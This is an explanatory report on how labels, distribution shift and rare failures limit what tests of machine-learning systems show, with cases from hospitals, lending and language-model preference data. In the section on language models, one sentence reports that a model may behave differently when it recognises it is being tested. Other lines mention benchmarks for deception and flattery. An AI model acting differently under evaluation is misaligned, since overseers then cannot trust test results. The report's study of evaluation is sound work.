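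Researchers can measure how much faulty training labels harm a system by correcting the labels, retraining the system and comparing the results. Philippov and colleagues had large language models relabel a standard collection of training sentences for the word-sense task, then retrained three older systems on it without changing anything else. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. This is good evidence that faulty training labels had lowered the scores, though it doesn't show that any particular new label is correct.

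## When do correct labels measure the wrong thing?

Correct labels can still be inadequate. A hospital's billing records, for example, may be accurate but make poor labels for a network meant to find the sickest patients, because they show how much patients' care cost, not how ill the patients are. A recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one is called a proxy label.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

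The best-known case involves an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This care was expensive, so it was meant for the patients with the greatest needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records from one large academic hospital, which outside researchers rarely get.

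The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

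A better algorithm would probably not achieve that full increase, because it would have to predict the illnesses that the simulation used as input. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, changing the label from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions raised the Black share of the top 3% from 14.1% to 26.7%.

The label was the problem because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare, discrimination and mistrust of doctors. Low spending could therefore mean that someone was healthy or had gone without care.

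The researchers found this problem only because they could link the scores to a second measure, the patients' health. A test against the recorded labels could not have exposed it, because such a test compares predicted costs with actual costs, and the algorithm predicted costs well. It would also have passed a check by race. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Testing on more patients would not have helped, since their labels would also have been costs.

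Doctors corrected little of the racial disparity in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the disparity. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the system. This removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

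### More information can make a model worse

Extra inputs normally help a model predict its label, but if the label is a proxy, they can make the model worse at predicting the outcome it stands in for. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains this using the tools that courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, in which arrests stand in for crimes.

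Suppose police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, and offenders in both commit six a year on average. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, had two arrests each last year. The one in the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed four offences, and the other eight. If both move halfway back to the average this year, they will commit five and seven, but their expected arrests are 2.5 and 1.75. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore rate the first person as the higher risk. That ranking is correct for arrests, but the second person is expected to commit more offences. A model without the neighbourhood information would rate the two equally, which is still inaccurate but doesn't reverse their order.

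The same thing happened with health costs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 inputs and another from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had. An auditor who judged the models by how well they predicted costs would probably have chosen the one that found fewer of these patients.

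### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Sometimes the label measures the right thing but exists only for some people. A lender can observe repayment only for the applicants it lends to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge who detains a defendant before trial doesn't find out whether that person would have reoffended. Researchers call these selective labels because past decisions selected which outcomes anyone could observe.

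Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600 defaulted. A lender now runs a new network on the same applications:

| | Officers approved, repaid | Officers approved, defaulted | Officers refused, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 545 | 15 | 140 |
| Network refuses | 25 | 15 | 260 |

The network looks better than the officers on the cases with labels. Of the 560 labelled applicants it approves, 2.7% defaulted, compared with 5% of those the officers approved. But it would also lend to 140 people whom the officers refused. Its default rate across all 700 would be 2.1% (15 defaults) if those 140 all repaid, and 22.1% (155 defaults) if they all defaulted. We can't narrow this range from the data without further assumptions.

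D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting on small loans. The cases where the system was stricter than the loan officers were easy to check, but the cases where it was more lenient had no repayment record.

Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same details on file. That fails if an officer refused someone because of something that came up in conversation but never went on file. It also fails if officers refused every applicant of a certain kind, because the lender then has no similar customers to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often don't work even when the file contains everything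 that mattered.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) examines 7,414 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, so it had no repayment record for more than half. To study the effect of the missing records, the researchers generated artificial outcomes for all applicants and then tested several models on the funded applicants alone. For every model, this test understated the difference in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged areas and the rest. The artificial outcomes came from a model of funded loans, so the size of the real distortion is unknown.

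Retraining can make the problem worse, because the network's decisions determine which labels it gets next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which a model trained only on accepted cases ends up arbitrarily far from the correct model.

The direct remedy is to lend to some of the people the officers would have refused. If the lender in the example approved a random 50 of the 140 and 10 defaulted, the network's overall default rate would probably be between 4% and 8%. Lending this way costs money, and a court could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose.

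### When competent raters disagree

For some tasks, no later event will show which rater was right. Even careful, well-trained raters may disagree about whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. Dataset builders usually reduce the ratings to a majority vote, so a 6–4 split gets the same label as a unanimous verdict.

Carelessness explains some of this disagreement, but much of it has other causes. One study reviewed in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at posts that some raters called hateful and others merely offensive. The raters also highlighted the words behind their decision. In 73.1% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. These raters seem to have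 noticed the same thing but differed on what counts as hateful.

A label from a single rater is even less informative. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) examines a task where people judge whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. It compares the original single labels with the majority vote of five new ones. About 23% of the "supports" labels and 15% of the "contradicts" labels changed to "neither" in the majority vote.

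An alternative is to score a model on how closely its probabilities match the spread of human answers. This can change which model looks best, as in this invented example with two comments:

| | Raters who chose "toxic" | Model A's probability of "toxic" | Model B's probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Second comment | 40% | 5% | 55% |

Model A matches the majority on both comments, and model B on only one. But A is 35 percentage points away from the raters each time, while B is 7.5 points away on average. B is therefore better for warning a moderator that people will disagree. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) finds that, on real cyberbullying data, models with the same accuracy on majority labels can differ greatly in how well they match the spread of raters' labels.

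A stable ranking of a few models is weak evidence that the raters agreed. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two groups of raters who judged the same answers from language models. The groups reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of items, yet their verdicts ranked six models in the same order. In a ranking of ten models, disagreement of this kind changed the order with a probability of 0.86.

Even the full spread of answers can't show how many raters would accept each label, because a rater may find two labels reasonable and have to pick one. Suppose 40 of 100 raters label a comment "toxic" and 60 label it "not toxic". If every rater finds only their chosen label reasonable, 40 would accept "toxic". If 30 of the 60 also find "toxic" reasonable, 70 would accept it. The recorded votes are identical, but a website that removes comments when at least half of raters would accept "toxic" would keep the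 comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that the missing information can't be recovered from such votes unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" option would be enough. They then studied how to choose a judge, a language model that grades other models' output in place of people. On a toxicity task, the usual comparison with single human answers ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh. When the comparison allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched the human ones 30% less well. Across 11 tasks, the usual method could pick a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method picked.

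The main weakness is that nobody had asked the human raters which answers they found reasonable. The researchers inferred this from the single answers the raters gave, under a range of assumptions, so the experiment shows that rankings can change but not which judge was best. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer on a small sample. In their simulations, having both for 100 items was almost as useful as having both for the whole dataset.

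### Preferences and grades behind language models

Much of the later training of language models relies on raters' judgements. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one picked. The label correctly records the rater's choice, but the developer wants answers that are true, useful and safe, and a rater in a hurry may pick the one that sounds more confident.

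Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, found signs that the grades in HelpSteer2, a collection of graded answers, measure the wrong thing. They searched for top-rated answers that resembled low-rated ones and had a model check 70 such pairs. The model judged 18 to be contradictory. Some of the top-rated answers contained invented citations or wrong dates. The researchers suggest that raters may have rewarded fluent, well-formatted text.

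Developers also use other models to grade answers. These judges often get a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. A rubric can reduce disagreement by specifying how to handle unclear cases, but it also narrows what the grade measures. If the rubric gives a point for citing a source, an irrelevant citation may earn that point from every judge.

Few people check whether a benchmark's grades match human judgement. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. A language model was the scorer in 24 of them. Only 11 had validated labels, meaning that a fixed rule derived the label from a known answer or that someone had measured the scorer's agreement with people. Another 25 had no such validation, and the paper's audit found problems with the remaining 8.

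### Is a disputed preference an error?

Song and colleagues also audited HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences that Anthropic released. Its test split has 8,552 pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person preferred. The audit had three steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated how likely the human choice was, first with no help and then after seeing a similar pair with its label. It did this with 15 similar pairs in turn.
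2. The researchers flagged the 450 pairs where the added examples changed the estimate in the most unusual ways.
3. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and decided whether either label was wrong.

Gemini confirmed 191 errors. It marked 31.5% of the flagged pairs as mislabeled, but also 18.4% of pairs chosen at random. Either the human labels are very often wrong or Gemini applied a different standard from the raters.

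The researchers then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. All three models reached the same verdict on only 48% of pairs. At least two of them confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. Song and colleagues attributed the differences mainly to how strict each model was about calling a label wrong.

As further evidence, they report that three other models rejected the human choice 73–83% of the time on the confirmed errors, compared with about 37% on the whole test split. This evidence is not fully independent, because two of those models belong to the same Qwen family as the model that flagged the pairs, and one reason for flagging a pair was that Qwen had already given the human choice a very low probability. The researchers acknowledge that the models may agree partly because they share assumptions.

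A retraining experiment gives better evidence. Song and colleagues reversed or removed the training labels that Gemini had rejected, then trained a model on the result. Agreement with the original human labels in the test split rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. The test labels were unchanged, so some of the rejected training labels were probably mistakes even by the raters' own standards. But the gain is small and comes from one training run.

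A label can be called an error when an answer contains a wrong date or when the rater broke a written instruction. If the label only records which answer a person preferred, a model's different preference doesn't make it false. The dataset also mixes conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A polite refusal could rightly lose in the first kind and win in the second, so calling a label wrong requires knowing what the rater had to judge. Most of the 191 labels are better described as disputed. New human raters could settle more of them by judging flagged and random pairs under the original instructions, without seeing the models' judgments.

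### Arguing that a label measures its target

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with tests of intelligence or anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They call the quality they want to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of that quality. No single figure establishes this. Researchers work out what should be true if the measure were valid, then check whether it is. The hospital study did not set out its findings in this way, but they fit:

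| If spending measured illness | What Obermeyer and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Sicker patients should cost more | In general, they did |
| Equally ill patients should cost the same, whatever their race | Black patients cost $1,801 a year less |
| Patients with the same score should have similar medical test results | Black patients had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia |
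| Other reasonable labels should select similar patients | The Black share of the top 3% ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% |

Spending seemed a sensible label because it passes the first check, but it fails the rest. The medical test results matter because a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed illness. Blood tests have different faults, so agreement between the two measures is stronger evidence.

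A label's validity also depends on what it is used for. Spending is an excellent label for an insurer planning next year's budget. To test preference labels, an auditor could have experts fact-check a sample of answer pairs and see whether raters preferred the more accurate answer. The auditor could also lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether raters then prefer it.

All of these checks need information from outside the dataset. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that, in general, observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labelling. A second proxy can sometimes help, but otherwise telling which it is may take experts or a dedicated experiment. Developers can at least make the problem easier to spot. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*,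 a set of consensus recommendations, asks them to document who chose the labels, how they produced them and where they used a proxy, such as cost as a measure of need.

In some fields, people don't agree on what the labels should measure. *Artificial or intelligent?* discusses using machine learning to select medical students and notes that there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor. A medical school could train a network on supervisors' ratings of past students, but those ratings record what supervisors value, so the school would first have to decide whether it values the same things.

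## Will a result from testing hold in use?

Even a test with correct and adequate labels measures only how a system did on the test cases. The system handles different cases in use, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender starts advertising to students. Such differences between test and use are called distribution shift.

### What can change

Call the input x and the true answer y. For a scan, y might be whether the patient has cancer. P(x, y) is the probability of meeting a given input together with a given answer, and it can be written in two ways:

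P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The bar means "given", so P(y | x) is the probability of cancer given a certain scan. Researchers distinguish kinds of shift by which part changes:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. A clinic sees older patients than before, but a scan with a given appearance is still equally likely to mean cancer.
- In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Cancer is rarer among the new patients, but tumours look the same.
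- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. After an industry collapses, a loan application from one of its workers may look just like last year's but be much less likely to end in repayment.

Label shift, a change in how common positive cases are, can by itself make most of a detector's alarms false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of negative ones (its specificity). If half of 1,000 cases are positive, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. If only 2% are positive, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 16% are right. Its accuracy is 90% both times. Developers often test on collections with many positive cases, so a clinic may find the alarms much less reliable than they were in testing.

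### Two worlds with the same inputs

An auditor can often collect inputs from a system in use long before anyone knows the true answers. These inputs may show that something has changed, but not how the change affected accuracy.

Suppose a lender's network uses only debt and predicts a default whenever debt is high. In the test, 600 of 1,000 customers had high debt, but only 450 of 1,000 new customers do. The table gives two possible explanations for the difference.

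| | Test | In use, covariate shift | In use, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, defaulted | 360 | 270 | 90 |
| High debt, repaid | 240 | 180 | 360 |
| Low debt, defaulted | 40 | 55 | 10 |
| Low debt, repaid | 360 | 495 | 540 |
| Network's accuracy | 72% | 76.5% | 63% |

Under covariate shift, 60% of customers with high debt still default, as in the test. Under label shift, 90% of defaulters still have high debt. In both cases the lender sees 450 customers with high debt and 550 with low debt, so it can't tell whether accuracy has risen or fallen. Data on a million more customers wouldn't help without their repayment records. If concept shift is also possible, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

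In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be calculated only if assumptions about the shift determine P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, for that data. Knowing P(y | x) is also enough to find the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that predictor.

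A lender that assumes covariate shift could reweight its test results. It would count each high-debt case 0.75 times (450/600) and each low-debt case 1.375 times (550/400), which gives the 76.5% in the table. This method, called importance weighting, gives the wrong answer if the assumption is false.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because the software fails to match some users to their records and enters zeros.

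The researchers simulated changed behaviour and faulty records, and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When behaviour had changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01, and a method that assumes faulty records was off by 0.41. When the records were faulty, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and the other method by 0.05. When both problems occurred together, both methods were less accurate than assuming that performance hadn't changed.

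### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a probability, or confidence, along with each answer. Garg and colleagues use it as follows:

1. On labelled test data, they find the confidence level at which the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy.
2. On new data, they count the share of cases above the same level and take that as the estimated accuracy.

One method estimates a classifier's accuracy on new data by choosing a confidence level so that the share of test cases above it equals the share the classifier gets right. If the classifier is right on 80% of test cases and its confidence is above 0.7 on 80% of them, the level is 0.7. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 65% of new cases, the estimated accuracy is 65%. For blurred images, newly collected photographs and many other shifts, the estimates were usually off by less than 6 percentage points.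 They were off by about 7 to 18 points when the classes included subtypes missing from the training data, as would happen if a network learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. The method assumes that confidence is related to accuracy in the same way on new data as on test data, but a network can be highly confident and wrong about an unfamiliar breed.

Networks also tend to be too confident when they predict common classes and not confident enough when they predict rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that therefore corrects confidence separately for each class. This allows it to estimate sensitivity as well as accuracy, which matters because a network that labels every patient healthy can be nearly 100% accurate when a disease is rare. MOVAL reduced the estimation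 error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. But it is designed mainly for changes in image acquisition, such as a different scanner, and it learns its corrections from labelled data collected before the change.

### Estimating accuracy from other networks

Other methods rely on a pattern across many networks. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. After they rescaled the axes, the points often lay almost on a straight line. For two collections of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Accuracy was lower on the new photographs, but an auditor who had the line could have predicted a model's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the familiar ones.

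Drawing the line that relates accuracy on test data to accuracy on new data requires labels for the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. In its experiments, agreement followed nearly the same line as accuracy, so the agreement line could be used to estimate accuracy on the new data. The paper does not claim that this always holds.

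Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves, including among models trained to detect tumours in tissue samples. Among models that were right on 95% of samples from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals stained and photographed tissue differently.

Different types of model can also follow different lines. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) finds one line for models trained only on images and another for models trained on images and text, so an auditor who used one type's line for the other would get a wrong prediction.

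Wrong training labels can reverse the usual pattern, in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised all the training labels, those that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. With clean labels, the usual pattern returned.

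### Equal scores, different rules

The tissue models that scored equally on familiar hospitals must have been relying on different things. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute this to underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of several rules a network will learn.

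Suppose every malignant lesion in a collection is dark with ragged edges, and every harmless one is pale with smooth edges. A network that uses only colour and one that uses only edges will both score 100% on a test set from that collection, but they will classify a dark lesion with smooth edges differently. Running both networks on photographs of such lesions would reveal the difference, but without a diagnosis it wouldn't show which network is right. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough to choose between two rules.

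D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary test scores gave little indication of which classifiers would do better on the pixelated images.

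Networks meant for clinics can also perform similarly in standard tests but differently on unfamiliar data. The performance of ten versions of a network for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of the versions had similarly reliable confidence scores for four familiar types of camera, but not for the unfamiliar one. In a skin-disease network, accuracy on one skin type seemed to depend on the random seed used in training, though the researchers call that result exploratory.

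D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion network that failed because it relied on surgical ink markings around lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous. The markings did predict the label in its data, so retraining with another seed would probably have produced the same fault. When the cause is underspecification instead, a retrained network may have a different fault, or none, at the same test score. Stress-test results for one version may therefore not hold for the next, even if the developer changed only the seed.

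### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A network takes a shortcut when it relies on something that predicts the label in its data but has no dependable connection to the task. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (John Zech and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known example, a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. On other X-rays from these two sources, the network had an AUC of 0.931, which is the probability that it scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. On X-rays from Indiana University, its AUC was 0.815.

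About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Networks could identify which of the two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking patients by source alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could therefore score well largely by recognising the hospital, but this did not help it detect pneumonia in the X-rays from Indiana.

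Average scores can still hide such problems. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested 1,800 chest X-ray models on 71,433 images from a hospital system that was not in their training data. Across all these images, models that did better on familiar hospitals also tended to do better on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. But the researchers found a subset of 55,000 images on which models that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60. For example, models with better overall scores did worse on patients with disease of the lining of the lungs.

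An algorithm had searched for images that would reverse the correlation, so some reversal was expected. However, the researchers checked the result on models not used in the search, and random selections of images showed no reversal. An auditor could not have identified these patients in advance from the overall scores.

Developers also find it hard to tell whether they have removed a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that corrected models did much worse on the final test than on the data used to choose their settings. The useful examples are those where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and there may be very few. If there are only two, a developer who tries many settings may find one that gets both right by luck.

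### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used tool that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released it in 2018. The model is not a neural network, but moving to a different hospital affects simpler models too.

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Part of the gap came from the labels. One of the study's researchers said Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, though its analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, and a doctor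 who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside studies, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version did better than the first in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The table shows its results when each site set the alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

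| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Patients without sepsis correctly cleared | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alarms were less reliable than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals, because Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37.

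The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the results also depend on whether patients or scores are counted. The last column counts each patient once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, only 2–4% of scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and limit repeat alarms. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

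### What counts as new to a language model?

The developer of a network that detects pneumonia can at least list the hospitals that supplied its X-rays. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of text that its developer usually doesn't publish, so an outside auditor can't easily tell which tasks are new to it. The training data may include some of the test questions but very little text relevant to other tasks.

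Broad training doesn't prevent shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects questions about images where misleading associations lead models to the wrong answer, and the best model it tested got fewer than 40% right. The researchers started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so this isn't an ordinary error rate, and newer models may do better.

The mix of requests also changes. People may use a chatbot for recipes one month and contracts the next, and outside auditors rarely have the logs that would show this. Importance weighting can't correct for a kind of task that the test left out. The correct answer to the same question can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election.

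The provider may also change the model without changing its name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version still called almost all of them prime, and the June version almost none. The model's behaviour had changed, but both scores depended on the mix of numbers in the test, and there was no evidence that the model had ever been good at the task.

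A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which is a separate problem from a change in the data.

### Stating the conditions of use in advance

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles write down an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a driverless train, this might cover the weather, the light, the type of track and what may cross it. Testers can then check whether they have covered each condition, and operators can stop using the system when conditions fall outside the domain.

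An accuracy figure depends on how often each condition occurs in the test, so a list of the conditions is not enough to interpret it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, accuracy would be 90.7%.

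Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the description of the domain. Experts estimate how common each condition is and describe how conditions depend on each other, as snow depends on the season. Software then calculates the probability of each combination of conditions and draws test cases in proportion. The result depends on the experts' estimates, which can be wrong or go out of date. Test data can also go out of date. Volkov and colleagues note that ImageNet's photographs date from 2012 and may no longer represent some classes.

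A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters could specify the languages, departments and letter lengths the model will handle. This is much harder for a general chatbot, because its users decide what to ask.

### Monitoring after release

Once a system is in use, its operator can compare its predictions with what happens, but often only after a delay. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans a month and its network gets worse in January. The first loans affected won't reach full term until the following January, and by then the lender will have made about 12,000. Early defaults give some warning, but they may not be typical.

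The system's warnings can also affect the outcomes it predicts. If a doctor responds to a sepsis alarm and treats the patient in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alarm will look false in the records.

Operators usually watch for changes in the inputs, but Leest and colleagues report that such changes are only weakly related to losses in performance. A whole group of missing columns may have little effect, while slightly outdated values in one column may do a lot of harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes tracking disagreement between models instead, to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. The method's guarantees hold only under certain assumptions about the shift, as expected from Garg and colleagues' proof.

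Leest and colleagues instead look for the cause. If they find in the software's logs that a fault has blanked out certain entries, they blank out the same kind of entries in old data with known outcomes. They then reweight those data to match current users and measure the model's performance on them. This generally improved the performance estimates in experiments with simulated faults. The method requires detailed logs of how the data reached the model, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have.

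When experts can supply the true answer at once, an operator can avoid most of these assumptions by having them label a random sample of current cases. If a network is right on 90% of 400 randomly chosen scans, its current accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%, provided the experts are right. But if 2% of patients have the disease, the sample will include only about eight of them, too few to estimate what share of cases the network misses. No expert can tell early whether a loan will be repaid, so the lender has to wait.

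## How much can tests show when most inputs are never tried?

Testers can try very few of the inputs a system could receive, even if users send only the kinds the testers expected. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of 20 tokens, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Many prompts are much longer than that.

As with training data, a random sample of prompts gives a good estimate of how often common behavior occurs, however many prompts exist, but it can easily miss rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. The same model would do it about 1,000 times a day if it received a billion requests a day.

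### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs at random. The probability that they see no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen tests is about e^(−pn). This equals 5% when pn is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, testers would have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. After n tests without one, they can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, the same limit as for documents sampled from a corpus. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in a million inputs takes about 3 million tests if none fails, or about 4.7 million if one does.

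Safety evaluations are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no cases of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930.

When some tests fail, auditors can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For x failures in n tests, its two ends solve these equations:

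probability of x or more failures, if the rate is p_low = 2.5%

probability of x or fewer failures, if the rate is p_high = 2.5%

Three failures in 10,000 tests give a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 10,000. With no failures in n tests, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule puts the whole 5% on one side.

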